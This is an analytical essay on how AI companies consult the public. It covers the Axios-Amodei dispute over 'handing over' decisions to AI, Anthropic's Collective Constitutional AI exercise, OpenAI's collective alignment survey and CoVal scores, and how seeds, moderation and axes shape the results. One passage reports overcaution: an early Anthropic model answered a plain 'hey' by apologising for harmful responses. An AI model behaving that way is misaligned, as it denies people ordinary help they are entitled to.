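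In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November), Mills (2026) reported that top AI executives were resisting a common view inside Anthropic, which she described as the view that humanity should "surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI systems". Critics said this would start people down a slippery slope to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

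This framing puts everyone on one line, from keeping control to surrendering it. Mills had reasons for placing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, towards the surrendering end. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to humans, and suggested a possible economy in which AI distributes resources according to what it thinks makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. Mills also reported his remark that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. She included a reply from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

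Amodei answered on the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. As Castro reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he objected that Axios had blurred the question of whether AI should govern society with the question of whether it should complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He opposes AI governing society, and wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks letting AI complete whole tasks is clearly desirable in many cases, but would slow or stop it in others, for instance to limit job disruption. According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he added that people may want to do some things themselves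 even when AI does them better, to keep their understanding and control of what matters.

The rivals look much closer together when the dispute is split into two questions. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Castro observed that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's stated position. All their companies sell products that automate more and more tasks. Amodei drew the same conclusion. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "doing anything different in their products".

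Each framing helps the people who use it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says that handing control to AI is extremely unpopular with the public. A single scale from keeping control to surrendering it therefore puts Anthropic near the end most people dislike and its competitors at the end most people like. Treating government and automation as separate questions lets Amodei agree with the majority about government and defend automation case by case. These advantages don't show which framing is more accurate.

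The slippery slope is a serious argument for keeping the dispute on one line. If letting AI complete more tasks gradually makes it impossible for people to govern, the two questions are not independent, because answering yes to the second partly means answering yes to the first. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Governments could then formally be in charge of systems they don't understand. Amodei accepts part of this argument. Building the next AI model is a task, but he wants limits on how much of it AI does alone, because capabilities might advance faster than people can control them.

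Amodei's earlier remarks are also hard to sort into his two categories. An AI that leads a research group completes a task but also tells people what to do, and an AI that distributes an economy's resources has a good deal of political power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address those remarks. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) and finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best, since people who use AI to write software have already given it some power to decide.

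The two sides also mean different things by a handover. Williams defines belief in a handover as wanting an all-powerful AI to have ultimate control over the future of the species, which goes far beyond the "some decision-making power" in Mills's first sentence. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition she used, because a person could easily reject Williams's version and accept Mills's.

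Other critics think both framings leave out the most important question, which is whether companies should build such systems at all. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that could replace people, and that the attempt is incompatible with a truly democratic approach. Mowshowitz says every alternative to a handover he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Executives who disagree about control can still agree that they will keep building, so in arguing with each other they are unlikely to ask anyone else whether the systems should be built.

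If a convener asked the public to rate, from 0 to 10, how much decision-making people should give to AI, many would have trouble answering because they want AI to find cancer drugs but not to write laws. Asking Amodei's two questions separately would be better, but some decisions could fall under either. For example, hospitals may soon want AI to decide which patient gets the last intensive-care bed, which is a single task but also depends on a rule about whose life comes first. Someone would have to decide which question covers that case before the convener could apply the public's answers to it.

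## Who set the questions when AI developers asked the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how an AI should behave, and both published unusually detailed accounts of the decisions their staff made. Participants voted on written statements or ranked sample answers rather than placing themselves on a single scale, and researchers reduced the results to single scores only afterwards. The accounts show how much the organizer still decides even when the original question has many dimensions.

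### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, which in 2023 was a list of principles chosen by its employees. For each practice prompt, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and Anthropic uses those choices to train Claude. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that had worked on other public assemblies about AI, asked the public to write its own list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and Anthropic's 2023 blog post of the same name lists the judgement calls behind it.

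The conveners first had to define the public. They considered recruiting through advertisements or through groups such as Black in AI, and settled on a sample of US adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to report that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilot runs without this filter, people had submitted meaningless or off-topic statements. The filter made the exercise workable, but it excluded people who pay little attention to AI, even though AI will affect them too.

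The 1,002 participants used Polis, an open-source platform that shows people one short statement at a time. They could agree, disagree or pass, and add statements for others to vote on. The conveners wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants then submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and kept only 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, which is hard to object to. It also removed proposals that a constitution could not bring about, such as having the AI report illegal activity, and proposals about the product rather than its values. One rejected statement asked Anthropic to keep people with a criminal record from using the AI. Participants could therefore decide how the chatbot should behave,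 but not who should have access to it. If a principal's main complaint was that the company stored people's risky questions, the project would probably have rejected that too.

To choose among the 275, the researchers gave each statement a score. Polis had sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted, and the score multiplies the estimated chance of agreement in each:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

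If 95 per cent of one group and half of the other agree with a statement, its score is only 0.475, so a large group can't get a statement accepted over the objections of a smaller one. Only agreement raises the score, so a pass counts against a statement as much as a disagreement does.

The researchers then worked down from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the threshold at 0.723, just above the 0.7225 scored by a statement with 85 per cent support in both groups. Huang and colleagues explain that they wanted a list of similar length because they knew that training worked with one, and that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. Even so, the length of the constitution that the public was supposed to improve on determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

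After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints them beside the company's own 58. The two lists share roughly half their concepts. The public list puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

A rule that rewards agreement across groups tends to remove the disputes that a convener most needs to settle. One statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups did not agree on them. The principles that passed include one favouring the response with "the most good qualities" and one favouring the response that is "most acceptable". Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could transcend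 partisan divides, but they concede that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

Under the public constitution, the model should be as helpful to the user as possible and avoid harming anyone. Both apply when somebody asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but the constitution doesn't rank one principle above the other. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

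Anthropic's engineers settled part of the balance between caution and permissiveness during training. Their first models were so cautious that one answered "hey" with an apology for its harmful responses. The engineers corrected this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness, guided by human evaluations, and found that this weight mattered much more than they had expected. In the earlier examples, the convener put this balance to the principals, but here it depended on a technical setting that participants never saw.

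The engineers also trained the public and standard models on the same practice prompts. Anthropic later said this was probably a mistake. A public principle has little effect if none of the prompts relates to it. This may be one reason people who tried both models found them about equally helpful and nearly equally harmless. The public model did, however, show less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

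The exercise had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that the company added one principle from the public process, which asks Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were ones it had published in May 2023. In January 2026 the company published a much more detailed document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits several Claude models among its authors and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic argues that publishing the document lets people give useful feedback, but people who comment on a finished text are answering questions that its authors chose.

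### Did the seed statements matter?

Huang and colleagues think the seed statements probably made no material difference to the final list, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. They published the seeds, the mergers and the final principles, so anyone can check part of this claim by comparing them.

Nine of the 21 seeds were included in the constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements. They include the seeds against racist and sexist remarks, threats and aggression, and endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Five of the seven seeds that the conveners had based on Anthropic's constitution were included, compared with four of the other 14.

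Much of this comparison supports Huang and colleagues. Nine principles are a small part of 75, and five are too few to explain why the two constitutions share half their concepts. Participants also clearly did not approve whatever the conveners gave them. The threshold lay slightly above the median score, so a little under half of all statements passed, and about the same share of the seeds did. The conveners had marked eight seeds as potentially controversial, including one about free speech and one about marginalised communities. None of those eight reached the constitution, although a principle about conspiracy theories resembles one of them.

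The argument about the first few voters is less convincing. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own. The first people to add statements had therefore just voted on all 21 seeds, and their statements became examples for later participants. The conveners included seeds because participants in pilots without them were confused and proposed things outside the remit. If the seeds helped keep proposals within the remit, they may also have changed which subjects people wrote about.

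Counting the surviving seeds could also exaggerate their influence. A participant who wanted to say that an AI should not be aggressive had no reason to write it after reading a seed that already said so, and if she had written it, the moderators might have removed it as a duplicate. Some of the nine ideas would probably have reached the constitution without the seeds. To measure the effect properly, the conveners would have to run the exercise again with different seeds and similar participants.

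Anthropic's exercise opened with a typical number of seed statements for a Polis conversation. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants, run by governments, political movements and other organisations. The median convener wrote 23 seeds before opening, compared with 21 in Anthropic's exercise. Seeds made up 17.6 per cent of the eventual statements in the median conversation and 77 per cent in the most heavily seeded one. In Anthropic's exercise, they made up only about 8 per cent of the statements left after moderation, which is another point in favour of Huang and colleagues.

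Participants also disagreed more often with opening seeds than with each other's statements, in 29.4 per cent of votes compared with 17.0 per cent. Majorities agreed with 70.1 per cent of opening seeds and 84.2 per cent of the participants' statements that conveners had approved.

Gelauff can't tell why. Conveners may be more willing to write divisive statements, as Anthropic's were with the eight controversial seed statements. Participants who have just read many agreeable statements may feel some pressure to write another. Moderation may remove the least popular contributions before they can affect the comparison. The formula that decides which statement each person sees next may also contribute, because it favours statements that others have agreed with. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement gets 121 times the priority of an equally extreme one with unanimous disagreement.

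A software bug gave all statements roughly equal priority between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with others to isolate the effect of the formula. That comparison would not show what participants would have written under different seeds. The 119 conversations did not come from a controlled trial, and many shared an organiser, including 22 run by one Slovak organisation.

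A seed statement can affect the results even if participants reject it. Polis groups participants along the directions in which their votes differ most, so a seed that splits them evenly helps determine how they are grouped. If the convener's statements divide people over free speech, Polis will tend to describe the public as divided on that issue.

### What moderators and software decide

In 59 of the 115 conversations where Gelauff could determine the moderation setting, nobody else saw a participant's statement until the convener approved it. In the other 56, statements appeared immediately and the convener could remove them later. Either way, Polis never notifies participants whether the convener accepted their statement.

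Conveners rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted, but a few very large conversations dominate this figure. The median rejection rate was 14 per cent in conversations where most people voted on nearly every statement, and 30 per cent in those with too many statements to finish. Anthropic's exercise cut a much larger share, from 1,127 statements to 275, although duplicates and nonsense may account for much of the cut.

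There is some evidence about whether moderators suppress unpopular opinions. Gelauff found 1,212 statements that at least ten other participants had voted on before the convener removed them. These drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than other statements in the same conversations. Most of the difference came from more people passing, and the increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. This is what one would expect if moderators mainly removed statements that people found unclear or irrelevant. But when a convener screens statements in advance and rejects one before anybody votes on it, there are no votes to examine.

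Conveners also added statements while a conversation was running in 61 per cent of the conversations. About 9.8 per cent of these additions were near-duplicates of an earlier participant statement, compared with 0.2 per cent that closely matched a later one. Gelauff thinks this may happen because conveners can't edit a statement and have to replace it to change the wording. The published data doesn't record whether a replacement corrected a spelling mistake or softened a demand.

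The developers of Polis also made choices. The software looks for between two and five opinion groups, so it can't report a single group. It reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations with usable records. It also starts each calculation from the previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the outcome. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in 9. He does not claim that the new numbers are more correct.

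Anthropic reported that Polis had identified two opinion groups among its participants, but two was the lowest number possible. The number can change which statement ranks higher, because each statement's score multiplies agreement across the groups. Suppose 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B support one statement, while 88 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B support another. The first statement scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.70. Now suppose that B really consists of two equal groups, which support the first statement by 100 and 60 per cent and the second by 80 per cent each. With the same votes divided into three groups, the second statement scores higher, by 0.56 to 0.54.

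### Four answers to each prompt

In its collective alignment exercise, OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts from imaginary users and asked them to rank four possible responses to each. It did not ask participants to read or comment on its Model Spec. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

OpenAI chose the prompts. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal*, a later analysis of data from the same participants, that the prompts covered twelve Model Spec principles that people could plausibly regard as subjective, such as being empathetic or avoiding erotica and gore. Participants could therefore disagree with the Spec on matters it already addressed but could not raise matters it left out.

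A model also wrote the responses. According to OpenAI, three of the four simulated different realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Hitzig and colleagues instead say that the four were drawn at random from a set of simulated viewpoints. In either case, participants could rank only the responses they were shown. If all four answers to a question about painkillers contained a long warning, someone who wanted no warning would still have to rank one of them first.

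OpenAI compared the rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec's text. Participants agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is encouraging for OpenAI but hard to interpret. If it measures how often people and the model preferred the same one of two responses, guessing would have produced 50 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from what the model had already learned about people's tastes. The figure also depends on the prompts, and would presumably have been lower if more of them had been about politics and sex.

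OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted changes and kept those that brought the Spec closer to participants' views. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

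OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected some because it disagreed with them in principle or found them impractical. It had already decided to be less open to changes higher in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. The participants did not see the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood what they meant.

OpenAI both wrote the proposals and decided whether to accept them, unlike in the Oregon school referendums, where a superintendent wrote the budget but residents could refuse it. Participants could not override the company when it declined to change the existing Spec.

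OpenAI defends the review by pointing out that participants judged one prompt at a time. A person who ranks a single political message has little reason to consider the effect of someone using the assistant to send millions. Participants also judged erotica without considering children's safety. These are good reasons not to adopt every popular change. But participants overlooked these risks partly because OpenAI's questions did not mention them, and a second round could have explained the risks and asked for their views again.

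OpenAI also acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback, that its sample was small relative to the world's population, and that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. It recognises that some disagreements reflect cultural divides, so no single default can satisfy everyone. OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment as one of its public feedback mechanisms, so later rounds may address some of these problems.

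### From criteria to a single score

Participants had one opportunity to introduce a consideration that OpenAI had not thought of. After ranking the responses, they rated six pre-written criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and they could add and rate their own. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so they could not support them, unlike on Polis, where a participant's statement can win over hundreds of strangers.

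Hitzig and colleagues turned these ratings into a score for any response to the prompt. For each criterion that a response meets, they add

contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

and then divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion with one rater has a weight of 1. With 16 raters the weight is 2, and with 81 it is 3. About 17 people rated each prompt's criteria on average, so a pre-written criterion typically had a weight of about 2.

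| Criterion | Raters | Mean rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a participant, who rates it 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Pre-written and moderately popular | 16 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Pre-written; half rate it 10 and half −10 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under this rule, a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. After cleaning, each prompt had about 15 criteria, so participants must have written most of them. Their criteria could easily have influenced the full score more than OpenAI's six did.

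The extra weight given to participants' own criteria would also make the rule easy to exploit. If a participant raises her rating of a pre-written criterion from 5 to 10, she adds about 0.6 to its contribution when 15 others have rated it too, but the same change to her own criterion adds 5. She could gain still more by writing the same demand twice in different words. OpenAI's participants had little reason to try this, because the company presents the score as a research tool. Participants would have more reason if a developer used the score to set an assistant's behaviour and explained the formula to them.

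In the last row of the table, raters disagree strongly. Half want a response to condemn a practice and half want it not to. OpenAI's rule lets these opposite ratings cancel, so the criterion contributes nothing and counts for less than a minor request from a single participant. Anthropic's selection rule also removed contested statements, but it did so by discarding those that either group disliked.

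Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version, CoVal-core, with at most four criteria for each prompt. A language model rewrote all the criteria in positive form, merged those that overlapped and searched for highly rated ones that didn't conflict, with human review. The researchers acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

One of their examples shows how this can settle a dispute over values. A user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full list, one criterion is that the assistant should discuss only economic advantages and avoid moral commentary, while another is that it should assess the effects on gender equality. Both had positive average ratings. The short version keeps the mention of gender equality and drops the instruction to discuss only economic advantages. Participants never chose between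 the two, although the choice affects whether an assistant gives people information they did not request.

The shortening seems to have barely affected how well the scores predicted people's preferences. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, the full and short versions ordered pairs of new responses the same way about 90 per cent of the time, and each matched the crowd's overall order on about three quarters of pairs. This supports the view that reasonable ways of combining opinions often agree. But the new responses were all versions of one that participants had already ranked first, so the test provides little evidence about choices between very different kinds of answer.

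Hitzig and colleagues write that there is no single correct way to combine the ratings, and they published the full data so that others could try alternatives, such as replacing the fourth root with a different weight. But the data can't show how other people would have rated the criteria that only their writers saw.

### Which choices were open

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey and CoVal |
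|---|---|---|
| Axis (which considerations count) | Partly open: participants could add statements, subject to moderation | Partly open: participants could add criteria, but only their authors rated them |
| Endpoints (how far the options extend) | Partly open: new statements could go further than the seeds | Closed: OpenAI supplied all four responses and the rating scale |
| Status quo (what stands without a change) | Closed: Anthropic's existing constitution | Closed: OpenAI's existing Model Spec |

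The entries for endpoints are less exact than the others because neither exercise had a scale of behaviour with two ends. The nearest equivalent is the range of options that people could support. A Polis participant who thought every seed statement was too timid could write a bolder one and see whether others agreed. A participant in OpenAI's exercise could write a criterion asking for something bolder, but couldn't add a fifth response to the four being ranked.

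The 119 Polis conversations were similar to Anthropic's in the first two respects, and varied mainly in how many statements the convener wrote and rejected. The convener also decides whether the status quo changes, since the software doesn't oblige an organisation to act on the votes. A government that promises in advance to follow the result gives participants more say over that decision than either AI company did.

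A company that can keep its existing rules whatever the result has obtained advice from the public, and would overstate the public's role if it called the outcome the public's decision. Still, there are sound reasons not to let 1,000 people rewrite a product's safety rules in half an hour, and both companies called their work early and imperfect. Neither company threatened participants with something worse if they refused to cooperate, so neither had the advantage that a threat of closure gave Oregon's superintendents.

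Reducing many votes or ratings to one number also brought back some of the problems of a single scale, without the median's main advantage. Both companies' scores ranked statements or responses instead of placing people on a line, so there was no median principal. Neither rule was strategyproof. In Anthropic's exercise, only 95 ideas could get through, so a participant could help her favourite statement by voting against others she found acceptable. But she would have needed to know about the cut-off, and with 1,002 participants her vote would rarely have changed the result.

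Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individuals, partly as a way to include people in policy choices that depend on information companies can't readily share. OpenAI's internal review might be one such case, since it considered product plans and risks that the data from OpenAI's participants did not show. In a study of 746 people, participants preferred being represented by agents to giving their views to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents reliably moved policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but they had more influence when told to be more verbose or less cooperative. A company that used them would have to decide what they should discuss, and its default instructions could affect whose agent prevailed.

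## Whether the axis can be found in people's own views

The argument's third premise was that participants' views do not by themselves determine which axis is used. A critic can reply that no convener needs to choose one, because a statistician could find the axis in people's answers or the participants could settle on it by talking to each other.

### Finding the axis in the answers

The usual statistical tool for this is principal component analysis. Suppose a convener asks each principal several questions, with answers from 0 to 10. Each principal's answers then correspond to a point in a space with one dimension per question, and the principals together form a cloud of points. The analysis finds the straight line through the cloud along which the points are most spread out. This line, the first component, is the direction in which people's answers vary most. Each principal gets a position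 on it:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The z's are her answers, rescaled so that each question has mean 0 and variance 1. The w's are weights whose squares add up to 1, so the analyst can't increase the variance of the scores just by using bigger weights. The first component uses the weights that give the scores the largest variance. The convener could then rank people by score and find the median principal.

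The result can depend on which questions the convener asks, although the method looks neutral because nobody has told the computer what the dispute is about. Suppose the convener asks six questions. Five are about how much detail the assistant should give on medicines, household chemicals, wild mushrooms, fireworks and electrical repairs, and each principal gives the same answer to all five. The sixth is about how long the developer may store people's questions, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (indefinitely).

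| Principal | Detail (same answer to all five questions) | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |

The two topics are unrelated, since the correlation between the columns is zero. Each question contributes a variance of 1, so the total is 6. The best weights are 1/√5 on each detail question and 0 on storage, which give the scores a variance of 5. Equal weights on all six questions would give only 4.33. The first component therefore measures only detail and explains 5/6 (83 per cent) of the variation. Principal 3 is the median on this component.

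Suppose the convener instead asks one question about detail and five about storage. The first component then measures only storage, again accounting for 83 per cent of the variation, and principal 4 is the median, although nobody's views have changed. With three questions on each topic, detail and storage tie at a variance of 3, and so does every mixture of them. The calculation then gives no single first component, and in a real sample the result would depend on a chance correlation.

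More participants wouldn't help, because a million people with the same pattern of opinions would produce the same two axes. A convener can get an axis about detail just by writing more questions about detail, without knowing where anybody stands. A team might easily do this by accident, because it has thought most about detail. Asking one question per topic doesn't solve this, because someone must still decide whether medicines and chemicals are one topic or two. If the topics are unrelated, one question on each produces another tie.

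When opinions on different topics are correlated, the choice of questions matters much less than in this example. If views on detail and storage had a correlation of 0.9, the first component would explain 97 per cent of the variation whichever topic had five questions, and people's scores from the two questionnaires would have a correlation of about 0.95.

A convener can check for this by having two teams write questionnaires on the same subject without consulting each other, then giving both to the same people. If the first component from each questionnaire puts people in nearly the same order, the third premise has little force in that dispute, since most sensible sets of questions would have led to much the same axis. If the orders differ, the axis depends on the questionnaire. The test is less reliable when the teams are alike, since two teams from one company might both forget to ask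 about storage.

Even with an arbitrary set of questions, the method can reveal dimensions that nobody had labelled. Suppose people who object to data storage also dislike an assistant that remembers their names or asks why they want information. The convener may have classified these questions under privacy, personality and safety, but the answers would form one component, which might reflect a dislike of being watched. The method can also provide evidence against an axis that the convener already had in mind. If answers to the questions about "caution" hardly correlate with each other, a single caution score is a poor summary of them.

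Somebody still has to look at the weights and name the component, and choosing between "dislike of being watched" and "secrecy" is a framing decision. The method also measures disagreement rather than importance. If all five principals wanted the developer to delete their questions immediately, the storage answers would have no variance and would drop out of the analysis, even though this would be the clearest demand anyone had made. Principal component analysis is therefore better for testing a convener's axis than for replacing it.

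### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Two people can disagree about how much an assistant should tell a stranger about medicines, yet agree that the amount of detail is what they are arguing about. List (2002), in *Two concepts of agreement*, calls this meta-level agreement, as opposed to agreement on the answer. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argued that discussion can help produce the conditions for meaningful majority decisions. People who discuss a question have to give reasons that others can accept, and in doing so they tend to identify the dimensions that matter.

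This would happen in three steps, which *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates with energy policy. First, people notice that some sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, so the trade-off between cost and the environment becomes their common axis. They then learn where the options lie on it, with coal at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between. Finally, each person forms single-peaked preferences along that axis. List thought the first step was the hardest because it requires agreement about values, whereas the second is often a matter of fact and the third a matter of consistency.

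If discussion works like this, the participants themselves fix the axis, and a convener who adopts it has not imposed anything.

List and colleagues tested the idea on nine deliberative polls, covering thirteen issues. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts. They send a balanced briefing paper to those who agree to attend. Participants answer the same questions before and after the weekend.

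Hundreds of people can't all be expected to have rankings that are single-peaked on the same order, so the researchers measured how close the sample came. For every possible left-to-right order of the options, they counted the people whose rankings were single-peaked on it. They then divided the largest count by the sample size. With three options, a ranking fits an order unless it puts the middle option last, and the best order always fits at least two thirds of people. The minimum is a third with four options and 13 per cent with five. Rankings spread evenly over all the possibilities would give these minimum figures.

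| Issue | Options | Floor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies, Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| Electricity goals, Texas (average of three polls) | 4 or 5 | 33% or 13% | 31% | 42% |
| Airport service, New Haven | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
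| Changes to the British monarchy | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

The average rise over the thirteen issues was 10 percentage points. It was 14 points for the seven issues that had received least public attention, and about zero for the airport, the monarchy and the Australian referendum, which people had already heard a great deal about. (The British figure is below the floor because some people ranked options as ties, which the calculation of the floor ignores.)

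Agreement on the best option declined on nine of the thirteen issues, so growing consensus cannot by itself explain why people's rankings fit a common axis better. In the Texas polls on goals, rankings moved closer to a common axis even though the options, which included low cost, environmental quality and reliable supply, have no obvious order. These results are the strongest support for the view that discussion can create a shared axis.

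But even after discussion, the best axis fitted well under 100 per cent of participants, and no more than 60 per cent in two of the three polls on goals. This is a bigger problem for strategyproofness than for avoiding cycles. The median stops being strategyproof if even one participant's ranking doesn't fit the axis, whereas List cites earlier studies in which a consistent majority ranking was likely even when only 75 per cent of people, or fewer, fitted one axis.

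*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation (2021)* reports computer simulations in which rational discussion tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, where a person may have several adjacent options tied for best. It argues that the shared-dimension explanation does not carry over to such preferences.

The order of options on the best-fitting axis also changed after discussion on eight of the thirteen issues. In Australia, the options were a directly elected president, a president appointed by parliament, and the Queen. Before the weekend, the elected president was in the middle of the axis and beat each of the others in majority votes. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle and won. Both the axis and the winner stayed the same among 227 non-participants whom the researchers reinterviewed. Both axes came from people's own rankings, so a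 convener who promised to use the public's axis would still have to decide whether to measure it before or after the discussion.

### How much agreement a shared axis requires

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that discussion may well bring preferences closer to single-peakedness, but they doubt that agreement on a dimension is a realistic or attractive explanation. Such agreement produces single peaks only if people accept the same two values as the ends of the axis, mean the same thing by them, and agree on the facts about every option. People must also treat the values as opposites, so that any option with more of one has less of the other.

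The principal who wants frank answers with strong warnings, for example, doesn't see "caution" and "freedom" as opposites. Ottonelli and Porello point out that once a group has supposedly agreed on its axis, anyone whose ranking doesn't fit looks irrational. Often that person has only shown that the group never agreed on what its words meant.

They also argue that it can be easier to agree on an answer than on the question. Many kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while meaning very different things by "equality". Similarly, a parent, a pharmacist and a civil libertarian might all accept an assistant that states maximum doses and adds a warning, even if they share no view of what the trade-off is. A convener who required them to agree on an axis first would be asking for more agreement than the decision needs.

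This objection is strong against the claim that a shared axis leaves pluralism unaffected, but weaker against the data, because a rise from 52 to 80 per cent needs an explanation even if nobody reached full agreement. List and colleagues accept that people may be copying rankings they recognise as typical of politicians they identify with. But they think learning explains at least part of the rise, because closeness to single-peakedness rose by 15 points among the participants who knew most at the end and by only 5 among the rest.

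### Whether the briefing paper supplies the axis

The result about knowledge has another possible explanation. Much of what participants learned was in the briefing paper, so the people who knew most at the end may have been those who absorbed it best. If the paper arranged the options along one dimension, they would have absorbed that too. The wording of the options could have had the same effect. The largest rise came on tax sharing, where the options were local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives and state requirements. The organisers' options already came close to forming an axis in that order, and that axis fitted best both before and after the weekend.

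*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, comes closest to testing this. In the New Haven poll, they randomly assigned half the small groups to discuss the airport before tax sharing, and the other half to do the reverse. All participants filled in the questionnaire between the two sessions. By then, closeness to single-peakedness on tax sharing had risen by 21 points among those who had discussed it and by 7 among those who had discussed the airport. After the groups switched topics, it rose by 21 points among those now discussing tax sharing and fell by 2 among the others.

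So the sessions, rather than reading the paper at home, caused most of the rise on tax sharing, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But the moderators tried to make sure that each group considered all the arguments in the briefing paper, so people who had only skimmed it may have picked up its axis from the discussion.

Consultations about AI raise the same difficulty. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues had members of the US public develop guidelines for how assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The organisers chose each issue and wrote a guide to educate participants about it before asking for their views. The final guidelines won 75 to 81 per cent support. The researchers consider a shared understanding necessary for finding common ground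 on contentious issues. That is plausible, but some of the understanding participants share at the end may have come from the organisers.

Meta has run two large online deliberative polls, one on the metaverse in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found that, on more than 90 per cent of the questions in each poll, people's order along the answer scale changed more among participants than in a comparison group that only answered the survey twice. The median principal may therefore be a different person after a discussion than before it. But the comparison group received neither the briefing material nor the discussion, so the result can't separate their effects. It also concerns people's order on each question, not whether their preferences are single-peaked.

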